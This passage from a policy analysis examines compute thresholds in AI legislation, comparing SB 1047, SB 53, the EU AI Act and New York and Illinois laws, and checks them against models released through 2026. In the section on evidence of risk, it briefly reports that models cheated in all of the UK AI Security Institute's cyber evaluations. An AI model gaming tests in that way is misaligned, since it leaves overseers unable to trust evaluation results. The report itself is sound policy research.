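Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws routinely use proxies, but they object to attaching the proxy to the model. (Ball is the policy writer who argued against compute thresholds while SB 1047 was in the Senate.) They would instead regulate the few large companies at the frontier, which they estimate number five to ten in the United States, and identify them by a measure such as annual spending on AI research or computing.

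Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A law that regulated OpenAI as a company could still have covered the model.

Suppose the law instead covered any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that trains 20 models a year for $60 million each would be covered because it spends $1.2 billion, though none of its models would have met SB 1047's cost threshold. Now suppose a startup puts all its money into a single training run that costs $150 million and uses more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered the resulting model, but the spending rule would exempt the startup even if its model were the dangerous one.

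Regulating the company also lets the law impose duties that aren't tied to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention protecting secret algorithms and watching for employees who might sabotage internal safety systems. SB 1047 came close to some of this by requiring security for covered models, but a company might store its most valuable training methods elsewhere.

Spending is an even weaker indicator than compute of what a particular model can do. A carmaker could spend billions of dollars on self-driving software without building anything that could help with a pathogen, so the law would have to exclude narrow systems. An academic group with a risky biology tool would fall far below any sensible spending threshold. Companies might also split into smaller firms to stay below the threshold. SB 1047 addressed a similar tactic by directing courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable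 if they had structured themselves to escape liability unreasonably. A law based on spending would need a similar rule for deciding which companies it covers.

A regulator would still have to decide which of a covered company's models need thorough testing. A large developer may train hundreds of experimental models a year, and compute is a reasonable way to choose among them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position allows for this because they want to give model-based rules less weight rather than abolish them.

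Their approach has since gained support. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. This would require a definition of "frontier developer", and the obvious criteria are spending, revenue and compute.

### Testing in two stages

The defenders' best argument is for using compute only as a first filter. In the two-stage system that Transformer describes, compute determines which developers must test their models, and the test results determine what restrictions follow. Similarly, according to Heim and Koessler, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then assesses the risk thoroughly.

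Without the first stage, every developer would have to test every model, which Transformer argues would ruin many startups. If thorough testing cost a hypothetical $1 million, it would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train, but 50 percent to the cost of one that took $2 million. That burden is the main obstacle to judging models by their actual risks regardless of size, as Newsom wanted. It would be lighter if the state paid for the tests, or if developers could use a cheap preliminary test to rule out most small models.

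A compute threshold can also save a lot of money. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 operations and none known above 10^26 when it was written. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models in a year, that eight are dangerous, and that testing costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold selects 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones, testing costs $20 million and misses two. Finding those two by testing all the other models would cost another $980 million, or $490 million each.

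Whether that is too much depends on what the missed models could do. If each had a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of damage, the expected loss would be $5 million per model, and testing everything would cost far more than it saved. If each instead had a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives per model, and spending $490 million to prevent it would be easily justified. Screening by compute alone therefore makes sense only if the dangerous models it misses are either very rare or much less dangerous than the ones it finds. That is doubtful for biology tools, and a separate screen for them would cost far less than testing every model.

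### Rules on process and rules on substance

Newsom's veto message called for rules based on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that some rules help produce that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the package is process regulation.

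Casper and colleagues think that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, because the rule might prohibit something harmless. But they think uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, since governments learn whether there is a danger by requiring tests and records. They add that without such rules, companies have a reason not to write their worries down. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court.

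A crude threshold is easier to accept when it triggers a registration requirement rather than a ban on release. If developers must register models above a certain size and the threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden Casper and colleagues consider practically negligible beside the possible harms. A ban with the same threshold would deprive the public of useful products.

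Most of SB 1047's duties were process rules, including the protocol, test records, audits and incident reports. The bill also let courts compare a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which is one of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. But the bill went beyond their list in places. They recommend that developers document their security and whatever shutdown procedures they have, while SB 1047 required developers to have a shutdown capability and reasonable protection against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled and well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Defending a data center against such attackers costs much more than paperwork, so their argument about negligible costs applies to only part of the bill.

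SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was clearly substantive. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI. SB 1047 would have come much closer to requiring this.

### Did SB 1047 follow its defenders' theory?

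Heim and Koessler, Transformer and the law journal article agree that compute should not determine which safeguards a developer must use. Heim and Koessler would still allow compute alone to trigger some precautions, such as strong security during training, as long as the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be safe.

The final text by the California Legislature meets this standard for some duties but not others:

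| Duty in SB 1047 | Did the thresholds trigger it? | Effect of tests showing little danger |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | yes | none; the developer had to reassess the model every year |
| Protocol, audits and annual statements | yes | none |
| Shutdown capability | yes | none |
| Security | yes | weaker protection could be enough |
| Safeguards against critical harm | yes | few or none might be needed |
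| Ban on release | no, an unreasonable risk did | no ban |

SB 1047 used its thresholds as a first screen for whether a developer could release a model, the most important decision, and mostly did the same for safeguards and security. For the protocol, audits, annual statements and shutdown capability, crossing the thresholds was enough to trigger the full duty.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the theory here. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption. If the developer succeeds, the additional duties for systemic-risk models no longer apply.

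SB 1047's limited duty exemption, in its early form, also fit the theory better. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer could certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for later modifications. If it couldn't, it had to put security, a shutdown capability and a protocol in place before training the model, then test it afterward. A model that passed was exempt from most further duties, while one that failed needed safeguards before release and annual certification.

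The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which proposed removing the exemption, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint of a "catch-22", because a developer had to claim the exemption before the model existed. That complaint doesn't fit the procedure in the Senate analysis, which let an uncertain developer train with precautions and seek the exemption afterward.

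The committee's other reason conflicts with the two-stage theory. It wrote that the bill was "predicated on the notion" that advanced models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so fully exempting some of them made little sense. Heim and Koessler hold that high compute is only a reason to suspect that a model is risky, in which case a good test result should be able to remove the suspicion.

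Two things make the departure less serious. Heim and Koessler are more willing to let compute determine duties when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies, and the $100 million cost threshold ensured that. SB 1047's largest penalties also required actual harm or an imminent threat. If a developer skipped the audit of a harmless model, a court could have ordered it to carry out the audit, but probably could not have fined it 10 percent of its computing costs.

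The more serious departure concerns models below the initial threshold. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of models above that threshold. SB 1047's nearest equivalent was the performance clause, which the legislature deleted.

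## The power to update the thresholds, and how later laws set theirs

After the performance clause was removed, SB 1047's only way to correct the threshold of 10^26 operations was to let a state agency replace it by regulation.

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency, which handles state purchasing, technology and personnel, to issue regulations updating the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25. The regulations would have been due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the agency missed the deadline, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it acted.

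The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and it had to apply to models that posed a "significant risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The agency also had to consider:

- how much compute went into training any covered models that had proved reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
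- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.

Only the item about dangerous covered models tied the threshold to evidence of danger. That evidence would not have included a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because it was not a covered model and nobody had a duty to test it. The agency might still have learned about such a model from a scientific paper or a public comment. But the tests that SB 1047 required would have provided much better evidence that the threshold could safely rise than that it needed to fall. Developers would also have sent their incident reports and compliance statements to the attorney general, and the bill did not require the attorney general to share them with the agency.

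No update could take effect until a new Board of Frontier Models approved it. The governor, initially Newsom, would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time, so a governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have removed a majority of the board.

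### What the agency could not change

The agency had no power over the $100 million cost threshold for new models or the $10 million minimum for fine-tuned ones. Apart from the yearly inflation adjustment, only the legislature could change them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June analysis that proposed the update authority, presented the fixed cost threshold as a protection for smaller companies. It said the $100 million was "baked into the definition" of a covered model and called the regulator's discretion over the compute thresholds "considerably constrained". The committee wanted the regulator to be able to raise or lower the compute thresholds, partly because it worried that too many harmless models would overwhelm the regulator. But because the cost threshold was fixed, raising the compute thresholds would have far more effect than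 lowering them.

Suppose that in 2027 researchers discover that a model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations, for $15 million, can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The agency lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 and the board approves. The model is still not covered, because its training cost is below the $100 million threshold. At the same price per operation, $100 million buys about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the new regulation adds only models between 6.7 × 10^25 and 10^26. If computing then becomes half as expensive, $100 million buys 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and the lower compute threshold has no effect.

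If several years of testing showed that no model trained with less than 10^27 operations could help anyone cause a critical harm, the agency could have raised the threshold to 10^27. At the same price per operation, that would have exempted models costing up to about $1.5 billion. Their developers would no longer have needed audits or annual statements, so the update authority could have provided a way to exempt harmless models, which the rest of the bill lacked. But the higher threshold would also have exempted a dangerous model if a developer with better methods later trained one with 5 × 10^26 operations.

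The fine-tuning threshold had the same problem. The committee hoped the regulator would adjust it once evidence showed how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. At $15 million for 10^25 operations, the $10 million minimum buys about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, so setting the threshold any lower would have had no practical effect. That amount is still millions of times more than the fine-tuning the committee thought could start to change a model's behavior.

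The bill also did not say which threshold applied to a training run already under way when the number changed. Suppose a developer started a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in November 2026, at a cost of $120 million. If the threshold dropped below that level in January, the developer could have learned that it should have written a safety protocol before it began. A court would probably have been lenient, but it would have been better for the agency to apply the threshold in force when training started.

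### Should the number go down or up?

People who agree that a fixed threshold will become outdated disagree about which way to move it.

The argument for lowering the threshold is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates using compute thresholds to trigger a pause in AI development, proposes watching for models that reach a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations matched the scores of an older one trained with 10^26, regulators could lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25. The white paper argues against using the test scores themselves as the threshold, because no set of tests can account for every risk.

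This method would base everyone's threshold on the most efficient developer. Mertens and colleagues found that otherwise comparable models could differ 41-fold in how effectively they used compute. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model from the most efficient developer would therefore also cover many harmless models from less efficient ones.

The case for raising the threshold rests on growth in computing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It notes that a fixed threshold covers more models each year and that the increase is accelerating. It suggests that governments could lighten the duties on less risky models while building their capacity to supervise the rest, or exclude some models altogether. Raising the threshold is the simplest way to exclude them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and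 Koessler likewise say that if the European Union's threshold is meant to pick out models at the frontier, it has to move with the frontier.

Both arguments can be right, because they assume different purposes for the threshold. A threshold meant to mark a certain level of danger should fall as developers learn to reach that level with less compute, while one meant to pick out models more powerful than any that people have examined should rise as models grow. The two soon differ widely. Starting from 10^26 in mid-2024, a threshold that halves every nine months reaches about 10^25 by the end of 2026. One that grows fourfold a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, reaches about 3 × 10^27, which is 320 times higher.

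Wiener defended the original number as a way to cover only frontier models, arguing that people had already tested the models below it. The legislature's instructions to the agency changed over the summer of 2024. The committee's June version required the definition to apply to models that posed "the greatest risk" of enabling critical harms. Because that wording ranked models against each other, the regulator could have raised the threshold as the frontier advanced and stopped covering older models that were still dangerous. The final version replaced "greatest" with "significant", which doesn't depend on how dangerous other models are. An agency that found a significant risk at 10^25 operations would have had to lower the threshold, even if the largest models were more dangerous. The legislature therefore asked for a number that tracked danger, but kept a cost threshold that made sense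 only for a law about frontier models.

A law could instead use two thresholds, requiring developers of the largest models to look for unknown dangers and developers of smaller models to run a cheap test for dangers already found in larger ones. SB 1047's agency could change the compute thresholds but not create a lighter set of duties, so it could not have set up this system.

### a16z's complaint

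Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) thought the agency would have too much power. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) objected to the bill's "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". It claimed that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on how the regulator could change them, and predicted that the bill would cover more and more startups.

The claim about guardrails was mistaken because the committee's June amendments already specified what an updated definition had to reflect and which models it had to apply to. a16z cited only the definition of a covered model, which left the number to the regulator, and overlooked these requirements, which were in another part of the bill. a16z also called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because many AI startups raise more than that from investors. But startups also spend that money on staff and other expenses that did not count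 toward the threshold.

a16z was on firmer ground about fine-tuning. At the time of its letter, the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost, so the regulator could have lowered it far enough to cover small companies that modified a covered model. Wiener added the $10 million minimum about two weeks later.

The letter's evidence on growth is mixed. It said that GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold. But it counted all the compute used to train each model, whereas the threshold counted only operations spent fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed. The broader trend was real, however. The number of models that took more than 10^23 operations to train rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, according to a16z.

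a16z also compared the bill to export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. But those controls measured speed, and an iPhone 14, at the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z cites, would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26. The comparison is still a fair warning about fixed numbers, because a rule written for a few exceptional machines ended up describing ordinary ones. But that is a reason to let an agency change the number.

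Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, had made a related argument in a June interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Midha said that better algorithms would soon allow models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations to match the capabilities of larger ones, and that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". But with a fixed compute threshold, better algorithms reduce coverage, because equally capable models can be trained with less compute and fall below it. Midha's conclusion would have held for the performance clause, but the legislature had removed that clause two weeks before the interview appeared.

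Critics can't easily object to a threshold both for being arbitrary and for changing. If nobody has a good reason for choosing 10^26, the number should change when there is better evidence. Midha avoided this conflict by opposing any rule based on the model, and wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Companies have good reason to want to know the rules before they commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run, but a year's notice of each change would have addressed most of that concern.

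### A percentile instead of a number

Sara Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically. She argued that a fixed cutoff works for measures like birth weight, whose distribution barely changes from year to year, but not for training compute, because a few models use vastly more than the rest and the amounts change quickly. Hooker would rank each year's models and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent. The ranking would use an index of several measures, including compute, and could compare biology models with one another instead of with chatbots. Her precedents include the European Union's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median disposable income and so rises as people earn more.

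*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, where Hooker then worked, also recommended dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere trains language models, so it had a stake in the outcome.

A percentile rule would always select some existing models, whereas SB 1047's threshold was above every known model in 2024. This would give regulators regular practice at examining models, which Hooker thought the new government AI safety institutes needed. A separate ranking for biology would probably also have selected Evo 2, whose training compute was 44 times below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

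However, a fixed percentage has no connection to how many models are dangerous. If developers release 200 models in a year, a top 5 percent rule covers 10 of them. If none of the 200 is dangerous, all 10 get unnecessary scrutiny, and if 30 are dangerous, the rule misses at least 20. A relative standard makes sense for poverty because people need more money to take part in a richer society, but a model that can help someone make a deadly pathogen is no less dangerous when developers train more capable ones.

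The result also depends on which models the regulator ranks. If hobbyists add 200 small models to a list of 200, the top 5 percent grows from 10 models to 20, although none of the original models has changed. A developer can't know its rank before training, because the rank depends on what everyone else releases that year.

Using the previous year's models would solve the timing problem. The Government Operations Agency could have done this under SB 1047. Each autumn, it could have calculated the training compute of the model at the 95th percentile and proposed that number as the next year's threshold. It could not have used Hooker's broader index, because the bill let it set only a quantity of computing power. Hooker warned that making a compute threshold dynamic would not fix all of its problems.

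### What Newsom's experts advised and what he signed

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice on regulating AI. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had criticized the bill. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Li, Chayes and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It advises policymakers to decide what they want a policy to achieve before choosing a measure, which might be training compute for one purpose and the number of users for another. It also says they should be able to change both the measure and the cutoff.

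The National Law Review reports that Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It keeps the compute threshold Newsom had questioned, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

SB 53 has no cost threshold. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 would have exempted a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, but SB 53 applies in full if the model's developer has $2 billion in revenue. Some developers face fewer duties under SB 53. If a startup with $20 million in revenue spent $300 million on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would have applied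 in full, while SB 53 imposes only its lighter duties, such as reporting incidents.

Revenue is even less closely related to danger than training cost is, because it depends on what a company sells and not on the model in question. The advantage of a revenue threshold is that a large developer stays covered for any model above 10^26 operations, however cheap computing becomes.

SB 53 also makes clear, as SB 1047 did not, that the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This wording also seems to close a gap in SB 1047 by covering a company that takes another developer's model, not itself covered, and trains it past 10^26 operations.

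### From a power to a recommendation

SB 53 originally let the attorney general update its thresholds, much as SB 1047 would have allowed. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a draft that let the attorney general redefine "large developer" every year from 2027. The definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the attorney general found that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft called for a report to the legislature with a proposal. Adding those developers would have required a new law. The draft thus based coverage on the frontier rather than on a fixed level of danger, much more explicitly than SB 1047 had.

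The legislature replaced even this limited power with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis. The department's task is to recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports.

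The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must consider what interested groups think, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. Defenders of compute thresholds value these features because they make a law easy to administer. The list has no equivalent of SB 1047's requirement to consider how much compute had produced dangerous models, although the department's recommendations must reflect technological developments and scientific literature.

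The department's task is broader in one respect than the one SB 1047 gave its agency, because the department can recommend replacing compute with another measure, as Newsom's experts advised, or changing the revenue threshold. But it can't make these changes itself. If the legislature responded to the first report with an ordinary bill in 2027, the bill would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the time of the report would need about 4 × 10^25 by then.

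Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but the compute threshold in the law he later signed is harder to change than the one in SB 1047.

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). This is close to Newsom's warning about small models, but the law does not cover those models until the legislature acts.

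### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act differs from both California bills in almost every part of its threshold.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Operations counted | not defined | original training and the developer's later modifications | all training, including making synthetic data |
| Financial test | over $100 million of computing per model | over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties | none |
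| Who can change the number | state agency, with the board's approval | legislature only | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Can the law reach a model below the number? | no | no | yes, if the Commission designates it |

The AI Act would cover the dangerous $15 million model from the earlier example. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations later posed the same danger, the Commission could designate that model or lower the compute threshold, and no cost threshold would prevent either step. The act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the compute threshold.

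But Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations also covers more harmless models. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, that many operations in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $19 million, which many companies can afford. The right to rebut the presumption of systemic risk helps, but the developer of a harmless model has to make the case that it poses no such risk.

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At the October 2026 price, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered large distilled models but not the small student models that researchers train for a few hundred dollars. Later amendments brought the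 act close to SB 53, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It too is aimed at large frontier developers, and it will require them to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the three states' shared approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a compute threshold is itself a detailed rule, and once several states have copied it, a change in one can leave developers with different tests in different states.

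CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE regulate only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have regulated auditors and companies that provide computing. A state that doesn't regulate computing providers has fewer independent records to check a developer's compute total against.

A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would restore the power to change the compute threshold and give it to a state commission. Its criteria include training with more than 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". Other criteria apply to the company, such as spending more than $500 million a year on AI research or having more than 500 employees working on AI.

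### California's review in 2026

In August 2026, after the break-ins during testing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law was still in its first year.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the thresholds, until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order named four subjects: placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify the safety documents developers file, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the list of incidents developers must report. It allowed the agency to consider others but did not mention the compute threshold.

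The announcement of the results did not either. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office says that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Several of these ideas resemble duties in the bill Newsom vetoed, such as the shutdown capability and the outside audits.

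If baseline standards applied to every AI company, it would matter less that a dangerous model was trained with only 10^25 operations. But independently testing every small company's models would bring back the expense a threshold is meant to avoid, so the legislature would probably still have to decide which models need the most thorough tests. The recommendations are not yet law, and the 10^26 threshold remains in force. The Department of Technology's first report on whether to change it is due on 1 January 2027, the same deadline SB 1047 had set for the first new threshold.

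## Checking the thresholds against models released since 2024

SB 1047 never applied to any model, but developers have released enough models since the veto to show roughly how its thresholds would have worked. Checking a model requires knowing how much compute its developer used and how dangerous the model is, both of which are hard to find out.

### What counts as evidence of risk

Nobody has publicly linked a model to anything as severe as a critical harm, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from developers' own danger ratings, tests by outsiders, and incidents.

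The leading developers rate their models before release and add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's two upper levels are High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. That comes close to the cyberattacks SB 1047 lists. But each company grades its own models on its own scale and often gives a high rating because it can't rule out a capability, and a developer that publishes no rating can look safer than one that does.

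Outside testers have less reason than developers to present a model favorably. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there may not succeed against a real company. AISI also reports that its results change when testers let a model use more inference compute, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

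Incidents involve real victims, but they come too late to be a warning, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A model with good safeguards may also cause no incidents but could do great damage if someone stole it.

In the comparison below, a model counts as risky if it meets any of three conditions:

- its developer gave it extra safeguards because it might help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
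- outsiders found that it could carry out an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish without help;
- it is about as capable as a model that meets one of the other conditions.

This is a low bar. It marks roughly the point at which a careful regulator would want to see the tests SB 1047 required. Meeting it doesn't show that a model could cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

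### Estimating compute and cost

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. When developers disclose enough, its researchers calculate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Otherwise, they often estimate it from benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the error could plausibly reach a factor of 5.

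Inferring a model's compute from its abilities also makes the check partly circular, because the result can't be independent evidence that compute tracks ability. Epoch AI avoids the method for reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on inference compute, and gives no figure for several of them.

Official records wouldn't settle the matter either. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' reported compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

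The costs in the table use the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour for an H100. The lower figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the higher one 16-bit. The costs are rough because prices may have differed when training began and some developers used other chips. Compute is marked "unknown" where no public estimate is precise enough to compare with the threshold.

| Model | Training compute | Source of the compute figure | Approximate cost | Covered by SB 1047? | Evidence of risk |
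|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's parameter and token counts | $3–6 million | no | no danger rating from DeepSeek |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | $440–880 million | yes | no danger rating from xAI at release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | $32–65 million | no | Anthropic's standard safeguards |
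| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | $61–122 million | probably not | OpenAI rating below High |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative | $140–290 million | uncertain | extra biological safeguards |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | $480–950 million | yes | about as capable as GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | unknown | none | unknown | unknown | High for biology |
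| GPT-5 (August 2025) | under 6.4 × 10^25, or about 10^26 | comparisons with GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 | under $190 million | probably not | High for biology |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | unknown | first to complete AISI's small simulated network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | unknown | High for cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.2 (by July 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | probably not | 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking |
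| DeepSeek V4-Pro (by July 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | probably not | same as GLM-5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (by July 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | probably not | behind the leading US models at hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | probably | Critical for cybersecurity; broke into AISI's hardest network |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | unknown | none | unknown | probably | same as GPT-6 Astra |

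The cost threshold hardly matters for the models with known compute, because at these prices every model estimated above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars even when researchers spread the price of the hardware over its useful life instead of using cloud rates. Claude Opus 4 is the possible exception. If Anthropic's chips performed twice as many operations per dollar as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the model would have cost about $71 million, and SB 1047 would have exempted it.

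### The first biological alarms

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The company said it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. OpenAI took a similar step in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as High for biology, and it did the same with GPT-5 three weeks later. Both companies called these decisions precautions and said they had no definite proof of the danger.

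These models matter most to the case for 10^26 as a measure of danger, because they are the first that careful developers thought might help with a weapon on SB 1047's list. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible. The estimate is closer to an educated guess than a measurement, because it is based on the likely size of an earlier, smaller Claude model.

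It is equally unclear whether GPT-5 crossed the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which would put it below 6.4 × 10^25 operations, though that figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low. But Grok 4 needed about five times as much compute as GPT-5 for similar performance, which implies about 10^26 for GPT-5. ChatGPT agent came out before GPT-5, and OpenAI probably built it on an older base model, so it would be surprising if that model had crossed the threshold.

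The first alarms therefore seem to have come from models within a factor of about two of SB 1047's compute threshold. That is surprisingly close for a figure that was not derived from evidence of danger. But a threshold in the middle of a group of worrying models will miss some of them. A threshold of 10^25 would almost certainly have caught Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, but Epoch AI's list, which seems to end in mid-2025, already has 33 models at or above that level and another 22 that might be.

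Later models make the 10^26-operation threshold look worse, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less compute than that. Some of these are probably small and fairly harmless, but it would be surprising if none of the others were as capable as Claude Opus 4. If any were, SB 1047 would have missed a model that Anthropic would have considered worrying by its own standards a year earlier.

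### Sorting the models

Seven of the fifteen models have usable compute estimates. The next table sorts those seven under three sets of estimates. The low case puts Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10^25 operations. The high case multiplies the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 by 2.2, puts GPT-5 at 1.1 × 10^26, and puts Claude Opus 4 at 2 × 10^26.

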